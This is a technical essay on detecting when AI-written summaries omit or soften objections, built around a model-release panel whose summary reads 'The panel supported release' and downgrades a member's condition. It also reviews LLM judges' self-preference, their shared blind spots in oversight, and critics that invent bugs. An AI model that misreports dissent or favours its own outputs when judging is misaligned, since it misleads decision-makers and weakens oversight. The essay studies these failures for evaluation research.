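Both methods miss almost every omission in which the main statement of a fact is gone but a full restatement remains elsewhere in the note. In one example, a critical finding is missing from the physical examination section, but the doctor's overall impression still cites it. Of the benchmark's 57 omissions of this kind, the pipeline's rule caught none and the evolved prompt caught 4 (7.0%), which is about the rate at which it flags sound notes.

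For the pipeline, part of this is by design, because the shorter version of the lookup instruction tells the checker to accept a fact that the note records in an unexpected section. Staying silent is also arguably correct, since the note still contains the fact. Fox and colleagues reply that the surviving mention was under a different heading in 55 of 61 such pairs (a few from outside the main evaluation), so a reader who consults only the expected section will miss it. Their own count weakens this reply a little, because in 37 of the 61 the surviving mention was in the assessment and plan, which is not an obscure part of a clinical note.

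An objection can also end up somewhere much less prominent. Suppose the panel's writer produces a longer report that omits objection B from its findings but states in its ninth footnote, "Errors on long tasks rose from 4% to 9%." The checker quotes this sentence correctly and answers "present", but a manager who reads only the findings still doesn't know about the errors. By the definitions used here, B hasn't been dropped, because the output states it. It has arguably been softened, because putting it in a footnote suggests that it has little bearing on the decision.

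Fox and colleagues suggest scoring each section of a note separately, but haven't tested this. There may be a simpler remedy for objections. The checker already returns a quotation, so a program can find those words in the output and record the heading above them. Another rule could then flag any critical objection that appears only in a footnote or an appendix. This is also untested, and the rule would need to allow for short summaries without headings, where an objection's placement doesn't matter.

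### Altering the source instead

Karkehabadi and colleagues' COVERAGE-TRACE looks for an item in the output without asking a model for a verdict. It alters the item in the source and measures whether the output becomes less likely. If the minutes are changed to say that errors rose from 4% to 5%, a summary that mentions a rise to 9% becomes less likely, but a summary that ignores the errors is as likely as before.

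A language model can assign a probability to each token of a text it is given. (A token is a word or part of a word.) For an output S with T tokens and a source X, the method calculates the average log-probability:

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

Here sₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over all T tokens. The method then replaces the item with K different alternatives, which gives the altered sources X₁ to X_K, and scores the same output against each one:

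omission score = −(1/K) × Σ [ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | Xₖ)]

A higher score suggests an omission. In an invented example, an output that includes objection B has an average log-probability of −2.00 with the real minutes. The average falls to −2.08 and −2.12 with two altered versions, in which errors rise to 5% and to 6%. The drops are 0.08 and 0.12, so the omission score is −0.10. For an output that leaves B out, the drops might be 0.00 and 0.02, which gives a score of −0.01. This score is higher, so the method ranks the second output as more likely to have omitted B.

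Karkehabadi and colleagues tried this on their 80 pairs of meeting summaries with four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. With up to three alternatives per fact, AUROC ranged from 0.764 to 0.825. Two controls suggest that the score depends on the right part of the source. When they altered a fact from a different example, AUROC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553, and when they deleted an unrelated passage, results were close to chance.

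In another control, the researchers reworded each fact without changing its meaning. This should have made no difference, but the likelihood of the summary often fell. After they subtracted this effect, AUROC was between 0.591 and 0.624. In one case, changing "simple" to "complex" in the source ranked the two summaries correctly, but changing it to "straightforward" reversed the order. Much of the original signal therefore seems to come from shared wording, so a summary that paraphrases an objection faithfully could look like one that dropped it.

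The test set is useful here because it is about meetings and includes types of statement that are closer to objections than clinical findings are. With Falcon-7B and one alteration per fact, AUROC was 0.888 for 20 quantities, 0.766 for 24 qualifications and 0.719 for 24 reasons behind decisions. Those groups are small, and an automated check found construction faults in 12 of the 80 pairs, although excluding these barely changed the overall results.

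Some of the "omissions" are also closer to softening. One summary has "a large share of primary schools" where the other summary in the pair has "nearly three quarters", much as the panel's writer turned three days into "brief". The method ranked that pair correctly but failed on another, in which "two years" became "several years".

COVERAGE-TRACE doesn't choose which facts to check, so it needs a list of them, like any other item-by-item method. It also needs access to a model's probability for each token in a given text, and someone has to write plausible alternatives for each item. Altering a quantity is easy. For a condition such as A, one could replace "will not approve release until" with "would prefer it if" and see whether the output becomes less likely. If it doesn't, the output probably doesn't depend on how firmly the member spoke. This would be an interesting test for softening,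 but the experiments didn't include it.

### Entailment and embedding detectors

Two older kinds of detector use less compute. One is an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another, in this case that a listed objection follows from the output. On the meeting summaries, the best entailment model had an AUROC of 0.640.

Karkehabadi and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5 14B a closed question, whether each summary covered the fact, and averaged its answer with an entailment model's probability. The result was only 0.622. This is the closest these experiments come to testing a closed lookup on meetings, and it suggests that the clinical results may not carry over. The model was small, and many of the summaries had kept a vaguer version of the fact, which is harder to detect than a clean deletion.

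An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and words with related meanings have similar lists. Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, used embeddings to find words in a medical report that have nothing similar in its summary. If the report mentions an infection and no word in the summary is close to "infection", the system flags a likely omission. The system runs without a graphics card, which suits hospitals that can't send records to an outside service.

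The detector reached an F1 of 0.91 on French summaries, but the test was easy because a model wrote the flawed summaries from reports with about half their sentences removed. On the meeting summaries, where the result depended on a single fact, an English version of the detector scored 0.501, the same as guessing. The method looks particularly unsuitable for objections. "Will not approve release until it tests other languages" and "suggested broader language testing" contain many related words, and "not" and "until" carry the difference in meaning.

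### Added claims need a separate check

Looking up each objection detects content the output has lost but largely misses content it has added. An invented statement doesn't remove any listed item from the output, so coverage stays the same. On the full benchmark, the longer pipeline's coverage score had a paired discrimination of 0.661 on added or altered content, lower than any of the eight open-check designs. The evolved prompt reached 0.978, though its score doesn't show whether it has found an invention or an omission.

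The pipeline therefore needs a second check that works in the other direction, looking in the source for support for each claim in the output. This adds little to the cost. The cheapest open check that tests only for support costs $0.004 per note and has a paired discrimination of 0.911 on added or altered content. That score is an upper limit on performance in real use. On the texts with physician-labelled errors, the best open check caught 51.3% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 10%, although it had no source to compare the texts with.

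In the panel example, only the support check could catch "The panel supported release." None of the lookups for A to E would flag that sentence, because it isn't meant to report any of them. The support check starts from the output, so it has to find a passage in the minutes where the panel agreed to release the model. The closest passage is one where a member refuses to approve it yet.

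## Measuring whether an objection was softened

The lookup marked objections A and C as partly present, but that doesn't show how much of each objection the output lost. A lenient checker might have marked them as present. To catch softened objections, the checker also has to compare how strongly the original and the output state each one.

### Aligning and comparing the passages

Most of the input for this comparison comes from the earlier steps. The record for A contains a quotation from the minutes, and the lookup returned the matching words of the output. A new model call receives both, with a few sentences of context around each. Objections that the lookup marked absent, such as B, skip this step because they have no passage in the output to compare.

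The call then compares the passages on five points. For A, the result should look like this:

| | Minutes | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | States as fact that refusal tests ran only in English | No mention of this |
| Scope | Refusal tests in other languages | "language testing" in general |
| Consequence | No approval until the team runs the tests | None, and the tests move to "in future" |
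| Attribution | One member | "Members" |
| Open or settled | Open | Reads as settled, after "The panel supported release" |

C mainly loses its target, because the output no longer sets the short testing against the claim of "no serious problems".

A, C and D share one sentence of the output, so scoring the whole sentence would give all three the same strength. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark on preserving diagnostic uncertainty in clinical text, deals with this problem by using a prompt that names a target concept and tells the model to ignore uncertainty about anything else in the passage. The model must also quote the shortest phrase that signals how certain the author is. In the panel's output, those phrases would be "suggested" for A, "noted" for C and "probably" for D.

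The same prompt forbids the use of outside clinical knowledge. A checker for minutes needs a similar rule, because it has to judge how strongly the member objected to English-only testing, not how dangerous such testing is. The prompt's scale also separates a diagnosis that the author finds merely plausible from one that the text explicitly calls unresolved. Objections need the same distinction, because the member who raised A has no doubt but the matter is still open, and a single certainty score can't record both.

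Matching claims in the original with those in the rewritten text can introduce errors. Belem and colleagues extended their work on single sentences to whole abstracts and radiology reports, where a model first had to do this matching. Between 15% and 25% of the matched claims from abstracts changed in certainty, depending on the model that did the rewriting, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In the radiology reports, only 2% to 5% of matched sentences changed. Belem and colleagues call these results initial evidence because they have not fully validated the matching step. The figures also leave out dropped claims, which have no counterpart to match.

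### A strength scale for the panel

The following scale is built for the running example, and nobody has tested it:

- 0: absent
- 1: a remark
- 2: a doubt or suggestion
- 3: an objection to a conclusion
- 4: a condition for approval

The checker rates how strongly each objection is stated in the minutes and in the output, and flags the objection if the rating falls by at least a set number of steps. The last row shows a milder rewording of A for comparison.

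| Wording in the output | Minutes | Output | Flag at one step | Flag at two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "suggested broader language testing in future" | 4 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| C: "noted that adversarial testing was brief" | 3 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| D: "thought the benefit estimate probably too high" | 2 | 2 | No | No |
| A, reworded: "one member objected that refusal tests ran only in English" | 4 | 3 | Yes | No |

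Both thresholds give the right result for the actual output. The two-step threshold misses the reworded version of A, even though the manager still wouldn't know that a member's approval depends on the tests. It would also miss C if the checker read "noted that adversarial testing was brief" as a doubt, which is a reasonable reading. The one-step threshold can raise a false flag over a single disputed rating. For example, it would flag D, whose wording hardly changed, if the checker rated it 3 in the minutes and 2 in the output.

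The steps also differ in importance. Going from 4 to 3 removes a block on the release, while going from 2 to 1 will seldom affect anyone's decision. One option is to set the threshold by severity grade, at one step for critical objections and two steps for the rest. That would flag A and C under every reading above, but not D. Increases count too. For example, removing "probably" would raise D from 2 to 3.

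The threshold can determine whether softening looks common or rare. Belem and colleagues used a five-point scale to record whether one text was slightly or clearly more certain than the other, or whether there was no difference. When models rewrote scientific findings as news, 44% to 75% of the rewrites differed from the source at least slightly in certainty, but only 4% to 16% differed clearly.

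### Scales from research on science writing

Researchers' scales for the strength of scientific claims give some idea of how reliable such a scale can be, though none was designed for objections. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) had annotators rate the certainty of findings from abstracts and news reports on a six-point scale. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The annotators had an hour of training followed by several rounds of practice and discussion, so casual raters would probably agree less.

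Counting hedges is a poor substitute for ratings of certainty. The number of hedges in a sentence correlated only moderately with its rated certainty (0.55). Pei and Jurgens give the example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which expresses strong doubt without using any word on their list of hedges. A language model they trained on the ratings reached a correlation of 0.63, or 0.57 on a random sample of findings. That is good enough to compare averages across thousands of findings, but too unreliable to judge one sentence.

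Annotators also marked certainty about separate aspects of each finding, such as numbers, probability and conditions. Overall certainty ratings were much lower for findings marked uncertain about probability, but only slightly lower for those marked uncertain about numbers. An overall score might therefore barely change when "three days" becomes "brief" in objection C, which is a reason to compare the fields of each record separately.

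A statement's certainty can also differ from its force. A condition usually limits a scientific claim, as when a treatment would work if the drug could be made stable, but the condition in objection A gives the objection its force. A measure developed for science could therefore misclassify "will not approve release until" as a qualified statement.

*Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) uses a scale closer to the panel's, because its levels are kinds of statement rather than degrees of confidence. From lowest to highest, the levels are no relationship, correlation, conditional cause ("may cause") and direct cause. A press release exaggerates a finding if its conclusion is on a higher level than the paper's, and downplays it if its conclusion is on a lower one. In the 663 pairs of papers and press releases that experts had labelled,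 144 press releases exaggerated the finding and 113 downplayed it.

The researchers compared two ways of training a model to detect this, using the same small set of labelled examples. When the model compared the two sentences directly, its F1, averaged over "downplays", "same" and "exaggerates", was 47%. When it rated each sentence separately and a program compared the ratings, its F1 was 57%, or 61% with more training data. Answering "same" every time would score about 25%. The hardest cases involved direct causal claims, particularly when the other sentence made a conditional claim. This is discouraging for checking objections, where the difference between "cannot" and "may not" could be decisive.

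Belem and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that comparing two texts together works better than scoring each one separately. They had models edit scientific findings to sound more certain, less certain or about the same, and then tried to recover the intended change. When gpt-5.4-nano scored each text separately from 0 to 1, the typical difference between the two scores was close to zero. Showing both texts together worked much better, especially with the larger gpt-5.4-mini and an instruction to reason first. Each row below covers 100 pairs, which the model judged in both orders.

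| Intended change | Judged less certain | Judged the same | Judged more certain | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less certain | 99 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| None | 4 | 62 | 9 | 25 |
| More certain | 0 | 3 | 91 | 6 |

The two findings can be reconciled. Wright and Augenstein's levels are coarse, and a single sentence is often enough to tell whether a claim is about correlation or cause. Their answer key also came from comparing separate ratings, which favoured the method that did the same. Belem and colleagues were looking for smaller shifts, such as from "suggested" to "strongly support", which are hard to place on a scale without something to compare them with. Although nobody has tested the combination, a checker for objections could rate each passage on the panel scale, then compare the passages directly when their levels are equal or one step apart.

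The near-perfect results in the table come from an easy test, in which most of the edits changed only a few words. Real rewrites are much less clear-cut. The 129 people who rated such rewrites for Belem and colleagues agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25). The judge's rank correlation with their average rating was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical rater. Most of the raters had no special training, and many of the pairs differed little in certainty, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 0.67 that Pei and Jurgens obtained.

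Some studies use model ratings without comparing them to human ratings. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly articles in eight journals claimed their main result. The model rated the abstract, discussion and conclusion separately. On average, the claim was weakest in the discussion in six of the journals, but not in the humanities and social science journals. Thelwall argues that human ratings were unnecessary because the question was how a model would interpret the text. That is reasonable for his purpose, but the accuracy of any single rating is unknown.

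His result also matters for alignment, because it suggests that one document can make the same claim at several strengths. Minutes may state objection A tentatively in the discussion and then as "will not approve release until" in the list of decisions. If the checker aligned the output with the tentative version, it would find no softening. It should compare the output with the member's final position and keep the other quotations for reference.

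### Weakening the objection or strengthening the claim

An output can report an objection accurately but still mislead the reader about it by overstating the claim the objection opposes. Suppose the minutes record the team as saying that it found no serious problems, and the output reads, "Testing proved the model safe, though one member said three days could not support that." Objection C keeps its full strength, but it now looks like a minor reservation about an established result. Because the reader weighs the objection against the claim, overstating the claim has much the same effect as softening the objection. The checker should therefore also compare the claim in each record's "opposes" field with its counterpart in the output.

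Research on rewriting gives more evidence of strengthened claims than of weakened ones. One example is the broadened conclusions that Peters and Chin-Yee counted. Belem and colleagues traced a radiology remark through repeated paraphrases, from "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) to "may be present" and then "are present". Each change could pass as a synonym. Larger models did not solve the problem. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of them, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku, while gpt-5.4 changed 46%, about the same as gpt-5.4-nano.

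Models can also weaken firm statements. Four of the five main models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the hedged scientific findings they rewrote, and lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the firm ones. If the same pattern holds for objections, a firm objection such as C has a substantial chance of being weakened, while a hedged one such as D is more likely to be made firmer. This pattern doesn't show a bias against objections, and the experiments couldn't test for one because they included no dissent.

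It can be hard to judge whether a note makes a claim weaker or stronger than the speaker intended. Fox and colleagues audited clinicians' reference notes and found that, in one collection, uncertainty restated as certainty was the third most common kind of discrepancy, after missing facts and outright errors. People make this error too, not just AI. One note recorded a doctor's tentative remark about a contusion (a bruise) as a definite diagnosis, which gives anyone relying on it less reason to look for another cause of the pain. But a doctor who says "I think" to a patient may be quite sure and merely speaking gently, in which case the audit was wrong to count the note as a discrepancy.

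Existing prompts may check for changes in only one of these directions. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) lists six questions for checking whether a summary matches the certainty of its source. Four ask only whether the summary is too strong, for instance by omitting "may" or "suggests". The other two, on probabilities and attribution, could reveal a change in either direction. A checker that used this list would catch the loss of "probably" in D, but it could easily pass A. A check for objections needs questions about whether the output is too weak, such as "Does the output present as a suggestion something that the source made a condition?"

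The checker should also count each change separately, because opposite changes can cancel out in an average. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the degree of certainty, increases and decreases became about equally common, so the average bias nearly disappeared, but the models still changed the certainty of about 40% of the findings. Similarly, an output that weakened A by one step and strengthened D by one step would have an average change of zero.

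### Whether softening is easier to catch than dropping

In principle, softening should be easier to catch than dropping, because it leaves text to inspect. Once the passages are aligned, the checker only has to answer a closed question about two short quotations, rather than search the output or prove that something is missing. The high detection rates on the edited findings support this, as does the fact that open checks perform much better on altered content than on missing content.

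That advantage depends on the alignment. Without a list of objections, a surviving fragment can make a loss harder to notice, as Fox and colleagues found with partly deleted facts. If the output says "noted that adversarial testing was brief", an open check will find support for this in the minutes and pass it. An item-by-item check avoids this problem by starting from C, but C is harder to judge than B. People often disagree about how strong a statement is, while whether the output mentions the rise in errors is nearly a matter of fact.

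Part of the disagreement comes from context. "Adversarial testing was brief" is only a remark by itself, but it becomes an objection when it follows a claim that the tests found no serious problems. The checker therefore needs the text around each quotation, though two careful readers could still give different ratings.

Polite speakers cause a different problem because their wording can understate their objections. A member whose approval is required might say, "I'd be a little more comfortable if we tested other languages first." Everyone present may understand this as a refusal, but a literal rating would be 2. If the writer quoted the sentence, the checker would find no loss, but a manager who doesn't know the member could still miss the refusal. If the writer instead reported that the member was withholding approval, the checker might flag an exaggeration. Comparing the texts can't show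 which reading is right, so the checker should mark the force as uncertain and leave the question to someone who was there.

Harmless rewording can also look like a change in strength. It distorted the scores in COVERAGE-TRACE and caused errors in the judge that Belem and colleagues used. Some of the judge's inconsistent verdicts were on pairs that differed only in wording, such as "may serve" versus "could function as", or in active versus passive voice. The judge often described the difference as minimal in its explanation but still chose one version over the other. Telling it to reason first raised detection of lowered certainty from 88 to 99 pairs in 100, but reduced correct "same" verdicts on unchanged pairs from 73 to 62.

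A checker that compares wording this closely may push the writer to state an objection more strongly than the speaker intended. In the panel example, it could flag D as softened because "thought the benefit estimate probably too high" has two hedges where the minutes have one. If a program passed that flag to the writer, the next draft might say that members rejected the estimate outright, which nobody did. The checker needs the option to answer "no clear difference", and it should treat a pair as unchanged if swapping the order of the passages reverses its verdict.

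## Choosing and instructing the checking model

Each step of the check is a model call, and someone has to choose the model and its instructions. The model that wrote the output can check it in the same conversation or in a fresh call. A model from another family usually costs about as much as a fresh call, while using several checkers multiplies the cost.

### The same model again

Having the writer check its own output in the same conversation takes little more compute than one extra answer. But the conversation also contains the choices that produced the output. If the writer dropped objection B because it treated the error rates as background, little in the conversation would change that. A fresh call to the same model starts without that history, but it has to process the source again, and it may also treat the error rates as background because its training is the same.

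The most direct comparison comes from programming. Qiu and Gill had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write code for 105 problems and tried different kinds of review before the final edit. They used the same model for every role.

| Review | Roles, including the writer | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 77% |
| The writer criticises its own code | 1 | 77% |
| One fresh reviewer | 2 | 77% |
| Two fresh reviewers | 3 | 75% |
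| Three fresh reviewers and a call that merges their reviews | 5 | 82% |
| One reviewer and a critic of the review | 3 | 87% |

The paper's text gives 85% for the five-role method in one place. One percentage point is about one problem, so the first four rows are effectively tied. Qiu and Gill think self-critique failed because the model repeated its own mistakes. They also suspect that a single fresh reviewer sometimes approves everything and sometimes lists trivia.

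This is weak evidence about objections, because the experiment measured whether the final code worked, which also depends on how well the writer used the review. A checker given the minutes and a closed question about each objection also has an easier job than a reviewer looking for unknown bugs. Still, the result gives no reason to expect much from simply asking the same model for its opinion in a fresh call.

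### A model from another family

A checking model from the same family as the model that wrote the output may judge the text too leniently because it resembles its own, and it may miss the same things the first model missed. Both are reasons to use a checking model from a different family.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports an experiment in which eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. Even models with some of the weakest answers did this, and neither the quality of the answers nor telling the models who wrote them explained the difference.

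Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found the opposite when models judged selections instead of generated text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selection they were scoring. When selections were labelled, judges were more generous to those marked as their own and harsher to those marked as another's, regardless of who had made them. Both results could be right if self-preference depends partly on wording, which a bare selection doesn't have.

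*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for that explanation. The researchers had models from four open-weight families compare pairs of answers, and no model judged its own. To separate favouritism from quality, they kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. The Yi judge, for example, gave Yi answers a support score of 49.7%, while the other three judges gave them 42.1%, a difference of 7.6 points. Across the four families, the difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Simply comparing the Yi judge's support for Yi answers with its support for the others would have shown no bias, because Yi's answers were the weakest.

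The judges also assigned a typical token about twice the probability when the text came from their own family. Controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61%. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with models favouring text they might have written themselves.

None of these experiments tested for missing content. Checking whether the output mentions the rise in errors leaves little room for preference, so self-preference is probably a greater danger in an open-ended check that returns an overall score. In either case, the prompt shouldn't name the model that wrote the output.

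Shared mistakes seem the more serious problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model, the judge, to mark other models' answers to multiple-choice questions, with the judge's own answers as the key. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had given the same answer itself. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. On the panel, the writer and the checker could similarly both mistake a politely worded condition for support.

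A checking model from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The 33% baseline is too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But Google's text-unicorn and another company's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though neither company has stated a connection between them.

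Kim and colleagues also found that accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different makers and architectures. Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that also includes the probability a model gives to each answer. They also found that models acting as judges favour models that are similar to them on this measure.

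### The second family in the clinical study

Fox and colleagues reran two of their eight open-check designs with the same prompts but a Gemini-family model instead of the GPT-family one. Paired discrimination was 0.951 and 0.961 on commissions but 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions, so the gap between the two error types remained. However, the design that asked about completeness and returned a score caught 19.1% to 20.5% of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 0.9% to 3.6%. No scored design using the GPT-family model had caught more than 8.3%.

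It isn't clear that the change of model family caused the improvement. The GPT-family model ran without reasoning, and the Gemini model's provider doesn't offer that setting, so the family and the amount of reasoning changed together. In the earlier comparison, reasoning alone brought the GPT-family model to 0.670, close to the Gemini model's 0.683.

The evolved prompt allows a fairer comparison, because both models ran it with high reasoning. On the 151-pair subset, the GPT-family model caught 32.1% of notes with an omission and the Gemini model caught 34.4%. Their false-alarm rates were 2.1% and 6.4%, but those are only one and three of the 47 sound notes. The two models seem to perform about equally here, so reasoning probably produced much of the improvement in the open check. The Gemini model was cheaper, at $0.028 per note compared with $0.046.

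With the Gemini model, the item-by-item check had a smaller lead over the open check. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the pipeline's rule caught 22.1% of notes with an omission and the open check caught 16.5%. Anyone building a checker should therefore turn reasoning on before trying another model family, and keep the item-by-item questions in either case.

### Several checkers and shared blind spots

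Another family could be more useful as an addition than as a replacement, provided it misses different objections. Suppose two checkers each miss 60% of lost objections, close to the 63% of omissions that the evolved prompt missed on the full clinical benchmark. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If they miss exactly the same objections, the second checker adds nothing and the figure stays at 60%. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is:

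0.36 + 0.24ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, and 0.24 is 0.6 × 0.4.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured such correlations on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. The table puts some of the paper's averages into the formula to show what would happen if the same correlations held for lost objections.

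| Pair of checkers | ρ | Lost objections that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 36% |
| One frontier model and one small open-weight model | 0.07 | 38% |
| Two frontier models from different companies | 0.42 | 46% |
| Two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 49% |
| Identical errors | 1 | 60% |

Choosing the second frontier model from another company made almost no difference, since pairs of Gemini models had a correlation of 0.40. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

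Hossain and colleagues use these correlations to estimate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to, with the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. The three frontier models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges made from five small models with two prompts each had an average correlation of 0.21 and are equivalent to about 3.5. On the main dataset, judges with different prompt styles were as correlated as judges with the same style.

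Part of the correlation between frontier models may come from mistakes in the answer key. A wrong key marks every accurate model wrong on the same question, and these false errors make up a larger share of the total when the models make few real ones. Hossain and colleagues found that adding errors to the key barely changed the result for their ten small judges. But those judges were wrong about 37% of the time, so the test is weak evidence that key errors matter little for models that are wrong 8% of the time.

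A small open-weight model is usually a worse checker than a second frontier model, which can cancel out the benefit of making less correlated errors. If it missed 80% of lost objections and its errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the frontier model it was paired with, the two together would still miss 49%, no better than two frontier models whose errors had a correlation of 0.56.

The clinical benchmark gives a rough measure of how often two methods miss omissions in the same consultations. Across its 112 consultations, the longer pipeline caught no omissions in 53 and the evolved prompt caught none in 35. If their errors were independent, both would have caught none in about 17 consultations, but the actual number was 28. Both methods used the same GPT-family model to judge the notes, which may explain some of the difference. Some consultations also had more flawed notes than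 others, which inflates this kind of overlap.

A different type of model may not avoid the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The maker of one decision model warns that it may read scope and negation literally, which would be a serious weakness with a phrase like "will not approve release until". But language models explicitly told to heed scope and negation still repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors. The experiment couldn't show why, though disagreement among the human raters may explain some of the overlap.

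If there are several checkers, the program should report a lost objection when any one of them can document it. A majority vote would discard an objection that only one checker noticed. Reporting every documented loss does produce more false alarms. For example, two checkers that each flag 6% of sound outputs will together flag up to 12%.

### Telling the checker to find fault

An instruction to be critical tends to produce more complaints, including bad ones. OpenAI ran into this with CriticGPT, a model that McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. The method had five steps:

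1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one as a reviewer would. They were supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries.
2. The contractors ranked several critiques of the altered code, including their own description of the bug.
3. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.
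5. For each new piece of code, a search procedure produced 28 candidate critiques. It picked the one with the highest reward score plus a bonus for every passage of code the critique quoted and commented on.

A larger bonus gave more complete critiques but also more invented bugs and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for training. Critics trained only on code without planted bugs did much worse in automated evaluations.

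Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone. These aided critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented or trivial faults, though more than those of unaided contractors. The aided contractors often kept or deleted the model's comments but added new ones less often. If people treat flags about objections the same way, they will remove a bad flag more reliably than they add a missing one, so a checker can flag doubtful cases when a person reviews its output.

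CriticGPT also helped with answers that one contractor had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor did so in only 6%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged, and a confident critique may sway the person reading it. CriticGPT was also a GPT-4 model, and inserted bugs are visible in the code, so these results don't show that it would detect an omission.

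Hostile prompts can even make an output less complete. In *TriAdReview* (Zhou, Dai and Ling, 2026), one model wrote technical documents and two others attacked them. The reviewers' prompts called one a "devil's advocate" and the other a "proposal destroyer". When the writer rejected a reviewer's suggestion, a model other than that reviewer settled the dispute. Across 75 runs on five tasks, the full system raised the average total score by 10.1% at seven times the cost. With a second scoring model, the gain was 2.7%, which was not statistically significant.

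The total score fell by 7.5% on requirements analysis, where the document has to cover everything a system needs. Completeness fell much further, from 4.4 to 2.8 out of 10. The devil's advocate suggested cutting necessary parts, such as a module for real-time sentiment analysis, and the documents became 17% shorter on average. Zhou and colleagues then told that reviewer to look for missing requirements instead, which only narrowed the gap.

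Each combination of task and system had only five runs, and the main scoring model was also the writer, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The reviewers also saw only the first 3,000 characters of each document. But the mechanism is plausible for objections. A checker told to challenge everything might challenge objection C itself, arguing that three days of adversarial testing is normal, and recommend that the writer drop the objection. The instruction should tell the checker to question how the output reports the objections and forbid it to argue with the objections themselves.

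### A reviewer and a critic

The best-performing review method in the programming experiment was one Qiu and Gill call Adversarial Review. A reviewer inspects the code, and a critic then checks the review for false complaints and missed bugs. The two exchange comments for up to five rounds, and the writer edits the code only after they finish.

The same design came last when Qiu and Gill measured the reviews themselves, using F1 to compare their comments on 100 pull requests with those of human reviewers. The reviewer and critic scored 0.457, a single reviewer 0.495, and two separate reviewers 0.503. One cause was that the critic accepted an unsupported rebuttal, as described earlier. The opposite also happened in one case, where the reviewer reported a real bug along with some doubtful ones, and the critic accepted them all and added another. The model that matched the comments to the human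 reviews judged three of the five final comments to be fabricated.

Qiu and Gill then changed only the prompts. The critic had to either agree with the review, disagree and cite the code that contradicted it, or raise a concern without a citation. If the critic raised a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed or refuted the bug. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested. Qiu and Gill wrote the new rules after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on fresh material.

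On 500 real software issues, Adversarial Review fixed 75.2%, compared with 71.6% without review, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. The review also sometimes misled the writer. In one case, the reviewer's output included a question, unrelated to the issue, about what would happen if a user called a certain function separately. The writer added code for that situation, and the repair failed its tests.

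The evidence rule would be simple to apply for the panel. A checker that reports B as dropped would quote "from 4% to 9%" from the minutes. A second call could cancel the flag only by quoting a passage of the output that reports the rise, not by arguing that the rise is unimportant. Nobody has tested this rule on summaries, and for a short list of objections it may add little to the second search for items marked absent.

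### What the checker sees and returns

The checker needs the full source, the output, and a description of who will use the output and for what decision, since severity depends on that. It should not get the writer's reasons for leaving things out. A note such as "I omitted the error rates because they are within the normal range" would be the same kind of unsupported rebuttal that made the critic give in. If the writer has a good reason, a person can consider it after the checker reports.

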